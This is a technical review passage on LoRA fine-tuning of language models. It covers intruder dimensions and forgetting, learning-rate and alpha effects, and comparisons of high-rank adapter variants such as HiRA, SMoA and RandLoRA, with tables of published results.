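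### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the pretrained ones. They measure resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. To count intruders, they do the following for every matrix:

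1. Compute the SVD of the pretrained matrix and of the tuned one.
2. Take the k strongest output directions of the tuned matrix, usually ten.
3. Find each one's highest cosine similarity with any pretrained output direction, strong or weak.
4. Count it as an intruder if that similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5.

They tested RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, LLaMA-7B on instructions, and the LLaMA2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning almost never did, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, but at that rank LoRA no longer saves parameters on this model's square matrices.

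This contrast is clearest among the strongest directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the whole spectrum of the models trained on code instructions, they found similar numbers of intruders from LoRA and full fine-tuning.

An intruder can also be a mixture of pretrained directions. A vector that mixes four of them equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each. *VeFA* (2025) makes a related objection to the definition, that permutations can lower the cosine similarity without any loss of knowledge.

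### Why a strong update creates an intruder

Suppose W is a 100 × 100 diagonal matrix with the entries 1 to 100 on its diagonal, so its singular vectors are the coordinate axes. Let v be the vector whose entries all equal 0.1. It has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with every axis. We add the rank-1 matrix θvvᵀ to W, where θ is the strength of the added matrix.

With θ = 15, the largest singular value rises from 100 to 100.5, and its vector still has a similarity of 0.91 with the old strongest direction. With θ = 150, the largest singular value is 206. Its vector is almost exactly v and has a similarity of at most 0.14 with every old direction, so it is an intruder. The second-largest singular value is 99.8, and its vector has a similarity of 0.96 with the old strongest direction.

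Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived the strength at which this change happens for an update in random directions. For a square matrix it is

θ* = 1 / (average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all pretrained singular values σᵢ)

where z is a number slightly above the largest σᵢ. With z = 101, the example matrix has a threshold of about 34. Across 18 real adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of matrices. Using each adapter's own median threshold would do about as well, but one can know that median only after measuring it. The formula was also good at telling matrices with intruders from those without.

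Intruders were much more common in some models than in others. With rank-256 adapters, they appeared in 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral-7B, 8% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none in OLMo-2-7B.

Full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders, which Xie and Alanwar attribute to how widely it spreads its updates. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the full updates had participation ratios of about 385 and 345, and their strongest new piece had less than 1% of the threshold strength. Spreading probably explains only part of this. At equal energy, a participation ratio of 385 can weaken the strongest piece by a factor of 20 at most, but some LoRA adapters on these models were within a factor of four of the threshold. The full updates were therefore probably smaller as well, or better aligned with existing directions.

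### Do intruders cause forgetting?

To test this, Shuttleworth and colleagues multiplied the singular value of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ below 1, without further training. They defined forgetting as how much fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining text. The table gives percentage changes relative to the unaltered LoRA model. QQP tests whether a model can recognize duplicate questions.

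| Model and task | Rank | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | −33.2% | 0.0% | −50.6% | −1.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −28.2% | −2.7% | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −15.5% | +0.5% | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 16 | −13.2% | −0.1% | −37.5% | −1.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | −7.0% | −0.9% | −12.8% | −4.3% |

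Moderate shrinking removed much of the forgetting and reduced task performance only slightly. Stronger shrinking sometimes reduced task performance a lot, as it did for the rank-16 mathematics model.

In a control on RoBERTa, shrinking a neighbouring pretrained direction instead of an intruder dimension increased forgetting, so shrinking just any strong direction doesn't help. But shrinking any part of an update moves the weights back toward the base model, which could itself reduce forgetting. The control therefore doesn't show that intruder dimensions do more harm than the rest of the update.

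In a better test of this, Xie and Alanwar amplified an adapter either only in the matrices above the predicted threshold or only in those below it, keeping the total size of the change equal. In Mistral-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 with amplification above the threshold and to 39 with amplification below it. The difference was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69, respectively. If the matrices above the threshold are more sensitive to any change, that could explain some of the difference.

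Strong directions can also be essential to the new task. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) restored the strongest, middle or weakest pretrained singular vectors in models tuned with LoRA and five other methods. Restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting the most for every method. For LoRA, it lowered math accuracy by one point on Qwen2.5-7B but by 27 points on Llama-3.1-8B. This edit replaces many more directions than the intruders alone, so the result doesn't contradict the shrinking test. But it shows that learning and forgetting can't always be separated.

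### Does LoRA forget less?

Biderman and colleagues found that it usually does. They measured how much Llama-2-7B retained by averaging its accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science. The continued-pretraining figures are for 16 to 20 billion tokens.

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 61.7% (r = 256) | 54.5% |
| Code instructions | 50.9% (r = 64) | 41.4% |
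| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 61.6% (r = 256) | 61.3% |
| Mathematics instructions | 56.7% (r = 256) | 55.9% |

LoRA forgets much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but almost as much when trained on mathematics. In continued pretraining on code, LoRA also learned less, and its learning rate was probably too low. But when trained on code instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's task score and still forgot less. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found less forgetting with LoRA on RoBERTa when task accuracy was about equal.

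Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, dispute that forgetting less is an advantage specific to LoRA. Biderman and colleagues had compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at the learning rate that was best for learning the task. Liu and colleagues instead tried several learning rates for each method and plotted learning against forgetting at checkpoints during training. In GPT-2, every LoRA checkpoint had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that learned at least as much and forgot less. Full fine-tuning also did better in Llama-2-7B. Lowering the learning rate makes full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too, so that tradeoff doesn't require LoRA.

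Their test on the 7-billion-parameter model covers only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning on instruction data gave a better tradeoff than LoRA. The test therefore doesn't contradict LoRA's advantage on code at that size.

Other comparisons found little difference in forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 MMLU questions with either method and forgot 176 with LoRA and 188 with full fine-tuning. On medical questions, it forgot slightly more with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found similar forgetting with both methods, and suggests that translation requires a smaller change to the model than code does. That would fit the pattern in the table, since mathematical text is closer to ordinary English than code is.

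### Learning rate and α

At a fixed adapter rank, the learning rate can determine whether LoRA forgets more or less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa at rank 8 with several learning rates and reached similar task accuracy with all of them. Higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) reports that high and low learning rates lead to qualitatively different models even at the same fine-tuning loss.

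The choice of α had a similar effect. RoBERTa adapters of rank 64 had few or no intruders with α = 2r but many with α fixed at 8. The adapters with α = 8 also forgot more, although task accuracy was about the same. Fixing α at 8 also made the effective rank of the updates much lower. At rank 768, it stayed below 50, compared with more than 100 for α = 2r and more than 400 for full fine-tuning.

These runs do not isolate the effect of rank, because in the α = 2r series Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the learning rate as α rose. Rank 64 trained at 1/64 of the rate used for rank 1, and combining a larger α with a lower learning rate keeps A near its random start for longer. They also found far fewer strong intruders when they froze A, with all its singular values equal, and trained only B. Part of the benefit of α = 2r may therefore come from how little A moves.

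### Learning several tasks in turn

Intruders can accumulate when a model learns one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. For LoRA, they merged each finished adapter into the weights before starting a new one. To test an earlier task, they retrained only its output layer. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well on the first task, but as training continued, LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster at every rank. The lowest ranks, which had the most intruders, lost the most. With LoRA, each new task added intruders to the merged weights, while full fine-tuning largely preserved the pretrained directions.

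*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT-base. Over five runs, average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%. Since LoRA forgot almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks much less well initially, so measuring only forgetting is as misleading as measuring only task score.

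### Do LoRA updates use their full rank?

*Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tests LoRA on two sizes of RoBERTa and three tasks, with r ranging from 1 to the full width and the learning rate tuned for each setting. The stable rank of BA grew much more slowly than r. Validation accuracy was good while the stable rank of the tuned matrix W + BA stayed close to that of W, and fell once that stable rank passed a threshold that varied by task and model. The paper concludes that LoRA works well because its updates stay effectively low-rank, not because a higher r brings it closer to full fine-tuning.

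Later measurements support the first finding. In the reinforcement learning runs by Kazakov and Javat, the update's effective rank was about 59% of r at r = 8 but only 8% at r = 128. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) found low stable rank even in single training steps under AdamW, although those steps used nearly all the available directions.

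The conclusion about why LoRA works is less secure. A small update of any rank leaves the stable rank of W + BA near its starting value, so the threshold may reflect the size of the update. Kazakov and Javat also found no effective rank that separated successful runs from failed ones. Training succeeded at rank 64 with an effective rank of 13.8, but collapsed at rank 128 with 9.7 and at rank 256 with 18.0. In the RoBERTa runs with different values of α, models whose updates had lower effective rank forgot more, so staying low-rank may help a model learn a task but doesn't reliably protect what it already knew.

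### Choosing between adapters with similar scores

Choosing a rank by task score alone may result in a model that has lost much more than the alternatives. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on code using LoRA and PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the strongest singular directions of W. PiSSA scored 40.5% on one programming test and LoRA scored 37.0%, while LoRA was ahead by about one point on a second test. But PiSSA raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.043, four times as much as LoRA did.

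The setting that needs to change may be the learning rate rather than the rank. Xie and Alanwar found that halving the learning rate for Mistral-7B at rank 256 reduced the loss of accuracy on HellaSwag from 9.2 points to 3.6 and raised GSM8K accuracy from 64.6% to 68.8%. The same change made almost no difference to accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, which had forgotten little at the original learning rate.

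If the model's other abilities matter, each trial should include the loss on general text and a few unrelated benchmarks, measured before and after fine-tuning. This matters most when α is well below 2r, as it is with α = 32 at high ranks. One can also multiply the finished update BA by 0.7 or 0.5 and repeat the measurements. If the loss on general text falls noticeably and the task score holds, the update was larger than the task required. When a model is fine-tuned on several tasks in turn, Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them all into one set of weights.

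## Can few parameters produce a high-rank change?

An adapter with a few thousand parameters can make a full-rank change to a weight matrix. Several methods use this to reach a much higher rank than LoRA with about as many parameters. Most of their reported advantage over LoRA disappears once each method has a well-chosen learning rate, although some evidence suggests that high rank helps on programming and logic problems.

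### Rank and parameter count are separate limits

A diagonal matrix is the simplest example. Adding 4,096 trained numbers to the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix produces a rank-4,096 change, provided none of the numbers is zero. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has twice as many parameters as the diagonal. To add an arbitrary diagonal, LoRA would need rank 4,096 and 33.6 million parameters, twice as many as the matrix itself. But the diagonal adapter can't make even a simple rank-1 change, such as adding 1 to every entry.

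#### Merging and restarting

ReLoRA trains a LoRA adapter for a while, adds BA to the frozen weights, and starts again with new thin matrices. After k rounds, the total change is

ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_kA_k

and its rank can reach kr. Ten rounds at r = 16 can reach rank 160, although only 131,072 numbers are in training at any time. He and colleagues point out two costs. Each restart discards Adam's averages, so the learning rate has to climb from zero again to keep training stable. The finished model also needs a full-size set of stored weights, because the total change no longer fits into one pair of thin matrices.

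Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ScaLoRA*, avoid the restarts by moving part of the weights between the frozen and the trained part during training:

W = (W_frozen + BA − B̃Ã) + B̃Ã

Here B̃ and Ã are the current B and A after each column of B and each row of A has been multiplied by a number. The method sets these numbers so that the next step comes as close as possible to a step of full fine-tuning. The ideal new adapter would come from the 2r strongest singular directions of the gradient, but computing those at every step would be far too slow. Rescaling takes little compute, and Adam's averages can be rescaled to match.

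Each ScaLoRA step changes W by a matrix of rank at most 2r, and over many steps the total change can in principle reach full rank. Rescaling a column does not change its direction, so the rank grows only as training changes the directions of the columns and rows. Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains over LoRA variants on language understanding, common sense and mathematics, for models with up to 12 billion parameters.

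#### Multiplying the pretrained weights

HiRA multiplies the low-rank product by the pretrained weights, entry by entry:

ΔW = W ⊙ BA

The rank of such a product can be as high as the two matrices' ranks multiplied together. At r = 1, the change to the weight in row i and column j is bᵢWᵢⱼaⱼ, so HiRA's change matrix is a copy of W with each row and each column multiplied by its own number. If none of these numbers is zero, the change has the same rank as W, with only 8,192 parameters. At higher r, the change is the sum of r such rescaled copies.

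SMoA, which Liu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, applies the same idea to blocks. It reorders the rows and columns of W according to its singular directions, takes K blocks M₁ to M_K along the diagonal, and changes each one separately:

ΔM_k = M_k ⊙ B_kA_k

The rest of the reordered matrix stays fixed. With two blocks and thin matrices of rank 16 in each, SMoA has 131,072 parameters, as many as LoRA at r = 16. It can reach full rank if both blocks have full rank.

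Liu and colleagues report average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, with r = 32 for every method:

| Model | LoRA | HiRA | SMoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77.6% | 81.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.8% | 86.7% | 87.4% |

Both methods score well above LoRA, but SMoA beats HiRA by less than a point. Liu and colleagues list twice as many parameters for SMoA as their formula gives, so it is unclear whether SMoA used as many parameters as LoRA or half as many.

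Liu and colleagues justify SMoA by arguing that weak directions of the pretrained weights carry information that a low-rank update would miss. This doesn't follow, because a full-rank matrix may need only a low-rank change. They also prove that SMoA can represent some changes exactly that LoRA can't. But LoRA can easily represent a rank-1 change outside the diagonal blocks, which SMoA can't, and they acknowledge that the block structure can be restrictive.

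#### Fixed maps and random factors

MoRA trains a square matrix M between two fixed maps. The first map compresses the layer's input to k numbers, and the second expands the result to the layer's full output. If both maps are linear, with matrices C and D, then

ΔW = DMC

has rank at most k and takes k² parameters. With k = 362, MoRA has 131,044 parameters and 22 times the rank of LoRA at r = 16.

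In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, MoRA averaged 72.5%, about five points below LoRA. The shortfall comes from HellaSwag, where MoRA scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and LoRA scored 84%. On the other seven tests, MoRA averaged 78.7% and LoRA 76.8%. Llama-3-8B shows the same pattern, with MoRA averaging 83.6% and LoRA 79.2% on those seven tests. Such a low score on one test looks more like a failed run or a problem with the answer format than a general weakness of MoRA.

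RandLoRA adds up products of fixed random matrices and trains only diagonal matrices that weight them:

ΔW = Γ₁RΛ₁S₁ + Γ₂RΛ₂S₂ + … + Γ_kRΛ_kS_k

R and the S matrices are thin, random and fixed, while the diagonal matrices Γ and Λ are trained. With 32 terms of rank 128, the sum can have full rank and has 32 × (4,096 + 128) = 135,168 trained parameters.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of full rank, the methods compare as follows:

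| Method | Trained numbers | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 16 | 131,072 | 16 |
| ReLoRA, r = 16, ten rounds | 131,072 at a time | 160 |
| ScaLoRA, r = 16 | 131,072 at a time | 4,096 |
| HiRA, r = 16 | 131,072 | 4,096 |
| SMoA, two blocks of rank 16 | 131,072 | 4,096 |
| MoRA, k = 362 | 131,044 | 362 |
| RandLoRA, 32 terms of rank 128 | 135,168 | 4,096 |

### High rank does not mean a closer fit

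A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so an adapter with 131,072 parameters can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible changes, whatever its rank. Zhang and colleagues note that the changes HiRA can make form a set of dimension r(m + n − r). The set of rank-r matrices, which are the changes LoRA can make, has the same dimension. HiRA can therefore make different changes from LoRA, but not a larger set of them.

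A method with a higher rank limit can approximate the ideal change to a matrix less accurately than one with a lower limit. If the ideal change were pure noise, the best rank-16 approximation would keep its 16 strongest directions, with about 1.5% of the energy, while MoRA with k = 362 and random linear maps would capture (362/4,096)², or 0.8%. If the ideal change had a few strong directions, as real fine-tuning updates do, LoRA could capture much more by choosing those directions, while MoRA's random maps would still capture 0.8% on average.

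High-rank adapters therefore need a fixed structure that suits the task. HiRA's structure, for example, makes large weights easier to change than small ones. Nobody has shown that most tasks need this, so the case for high-rank adapters depends on experiments.

### Is the problem how LoRA is trained?

LoRA could also fall short of full fine-tuning because training moves A and B poorly, even when a good low-rank change exists. With a small learning rate η, and leaving out the factor α/r, one step of gradient descent on the two matrices changes their product by about

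−η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA)

whereas full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. As in factorized pretraining, the step therefore depends on how the product is divided between A and B. For example, if both are single numbers equal to 1, the step is −2ηG, but if B is 10 and A is 0.1, it is about −100ηG.

LoRA-Pro corrects this by choosing the changes δB and δA that minimize

‖δB·A + B·δA + G‖²

In the example with single numbers, this makes the step exactly −ηG, however the product is split between the two factors. For larger matrices, LoRA-Pro follows the whole gradient except the part that lies outside both the column space of B and the row space of A. It can compute the changes to A and B from their ordinary gradients, without computing the full gradient G. The total update after training still has rank at most r.

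Many pairs of δB and δA give the same step, and LoRA-Pro picks the pair closest to the ordinary gradients. Gao and Tan (2026), in *ODELoRA*, instead pick the pair that keeps A and B balanced in size. They treat training as a continuous path and follow it with standard numerical methods for differential equations. The most accurate of these methods evaluates the gradient four times per step. Training was more stable than with earlier methods in their tests, which covered matrix recovery and networks that solve physics equations but not language models.

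LoRA-Pro imitates gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses AdamW. *LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026) therefore also projects Adam's two averages into the low-rank subspace, which removes the need to choose α. The paper reports that LoFT consistently beats standard LoRA and substantially narrows the gap to full fine-tuning. Low rank can't have caused the part of the gap that LoFT closes, because LoFT's adapter has the same rank as LoRA's. But as with the high-rank methods, this conclusion depends on how well the LoRA baseline was tuned.

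#### Starting rank 1 in a better direction

The effect of training is easiest to see at rank 1. In *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) fine-tuned BLIP-2, a model that takes images and text, to caption photographs. CIDEr measures how closely the captions match human ones.

| Adapter | Adapted layers | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 1 | 6 | 98.1 |
| PiSSA, r = 1 | 6 | 130.4 |
| LoRA, r = 8 | 6 | 138.5 |
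| LoRA, r = 1 | all | 140.4 |
| Gap-Init, r = 1 | 6 | 140.6 |

Gap-Init, the paper's own method, beat rank-8 LoRA with a rank-1 adapter on the same number of layers, just by starting from a different point. Without this result, the first and third rows would suggest that the task needs a rank above 1. Gap-Init computes the average difference between text and image vectors in each layer from a small set of examples, starts B along that direction and sets A to zero.

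Zhao and colleagues attribute LoRA's failure to its random starting direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction, so a rank-1 adapter may capture very little of the useful gradient at the start. This can't be the whole explanation, because rank-1 LoRA with the usual random start did almost as well as Gap-Init when it covered all layers. Gap-Init also changes which of the two matrices starts at zero, and that alone can change the best learning rate. Starting B in a random direction with A at zero would separate the effect of the direction from the effect of which matrix starts at zero.

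### What happens when every method is tuned?

He et al. compared LoRA with about 19 of its published variants, using the same code for each. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematics examples or 100,000 programming examples, trying eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 for each method. The adapters were roughly equal in size, with about 21 to 24 million parameters for the methods below. The table gives the highest possible rank of each method's change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, its GSM8K accuracy at one low learning rate, and its best result at any rate.

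| Method | Highest rank | GSM8K at 0.00001 | Best GSM8K | Best HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8 | 64.4% | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| LoRA+ | 8 | 70.3% | 75.6% | 47.6% |
| MELoRA | 16 | 71.7% | 72.0% | 45.9% |
| RaSA | 39 | 61.9% | 74.3% | 49.3% |
| DenseLoRA | 192 | 63.8% | 74.8% | 48.0% |
| RandLoRA | 1,024 | 64.8% | 75.6% | 50.3% |
| HiRA | 4,096 | 7.4% | 72.1% | 45.1% |

MELoRA places several small LoRA adapters along the diagonal of the matrix, which here doubles the rank without adding parameters. It scored 3.5 points below LoRA when each method used its best learning rate, although it beat LoRA by more than seven points at the low learning rate. That lead is weak evidence for a benefit of higher rank, because LoRA+ had a similar lead at the low learning rate without increasing the rank. LoRA+ trains B at 16 times the learning rate of A, and its lead also vanished after tuning. ReLoRA,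 which merged its adapters three to five times in each run, reached only 71.9% on GSM8K and 47.0% on HumanEval.

These results favour the view that training matters more than rank. Changing only the learning rate worked as well as more elaborate remedies, and raised LoRA's accuracy on GSM8K by 11 points. Variants that take larger steps look better mainly at low learning rates.

HiRA may still have been poorly tuned, since its scores were rising at the highest learning rate tested. Pretrained weights are small numbers, so multiplying BA by them makes the change to the model much smaller, and HiRA needs a higher learning rate to compensate. He and colleagues also tested image classification with learning rates up to 0.005, and HiRA averaged 90.6% over seven datasets, close to LoRA's 90.8%. This similar result makes it less likely that HiRA's large lead in Liu and colleagues' tests comes from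 rank alone, although the tasks and models differ.

RaSA, which shares some of its directions between layers, had the best average on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests. With RoBERTa-base, it scored 81.4, compared with 79.7 for LoRA. More than half of that lead came from a single small test, on which RaSA scored 56.3%, the same as many models whose training had collapsed. The rest of the lead depends on using one learning rate for all the tests. With the best rate for each of the other eight tests, LoRA averages 85.1 and RaSA 84.9.

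Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Higher Rank*, provide a more direct comparison of rank and parameter count on eight of the same tests, with one learning rate for each model:

| Adapter | Highest rank | Relative size | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 16 | 16 | 1 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| MELoRA | 64 | 1 | 82.9 | 85.5 |
| LoRA, r = 32 | 32 | 2 | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| TopLoRA, r = 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 84.1 | 86.4 |

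Quadrupling the rank without adding parameters made no difference, while doubling both helped a little. TopLoRA, the paper's own method, did best, and it doesn't raise the rank. It inserts a diagonal matrix between B and A that depends on the current token, so each token gets a different combination of the same eight directions. Because the change differs from token to token, it can't be merged into W after training. Part of TopLoRA's lead could come from the shared learning rate, which may suit some methods better than others.

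### Where high rank may help

The best sign of a benefit from high rank in He and colleagues' study is RandLoRA's HumanEval score, which was 2.1 points higher than LoRA's with 11% more parameters. Raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 128, which takes 16 times as many parameters, improved its best score by 3.1 points, to 51.3%. RandLoRA achieved about two thirds of that improvement with far fewer parameters. This fits the other evidence that code benefits more than mathematics from a higher rank. But 2.1 points is only three or four problems on this test, and He and colleagues trained each model once.

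DenseLoRA gives weaker evidence from image classification, where it averaged 91.2%, less than half a point above LoRA. The largest gap between adapters of similar size is on Kazakov and Javat's logic puzzles, where a high-rank adapter beat LoRA, though each was run only once. Mathematics is a poor test of whether high rank helps, since low-rank adapters already do well on it. Comparing RandLoRA and LoRA at equal size on puzzles or code would be more informative.

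He and colleagues did not test SMoA, MoRA, ScaLoRA, LoRA-Pro or LoFT, so the advantages reported for these methods still need a comparison of this kind. The study is also limited because they tuned only the learning rate and chose the best rate using the same test scores they report.

High-rank adapters also take more time and memory than their parameter counts suggest, because the computer has to work with larger matrices during training. He and colleagues measured both for Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU:

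| Method | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 8 | 4.7 hours | 30.1 GB |
| MELoRA | 6.8 hours | 30.8 GB |
| HiRA | 8.2 hours | 39.7 GB |
| RandLoRA, rank up to 1,024 | 13.4 hours | 41.2 GB |
| RandLoRA, no limit on rank | 39.5 hours | 81.6 GB |

If a well-tuned LoRA adapter still falls short, raising r is usually the better next step. Going from r = 8 to r = 128 on this model adds about 315 million parameters. With their gradients and Adam's averages, all stored as 32-bit numbers, they take about 5 GB, less than half the memory that the smaller version of RandLoRA adds. A high-rank adapter with few parameters makes more sense when the size of each stored adapter matters, for example when one model serves thousands of tasks.
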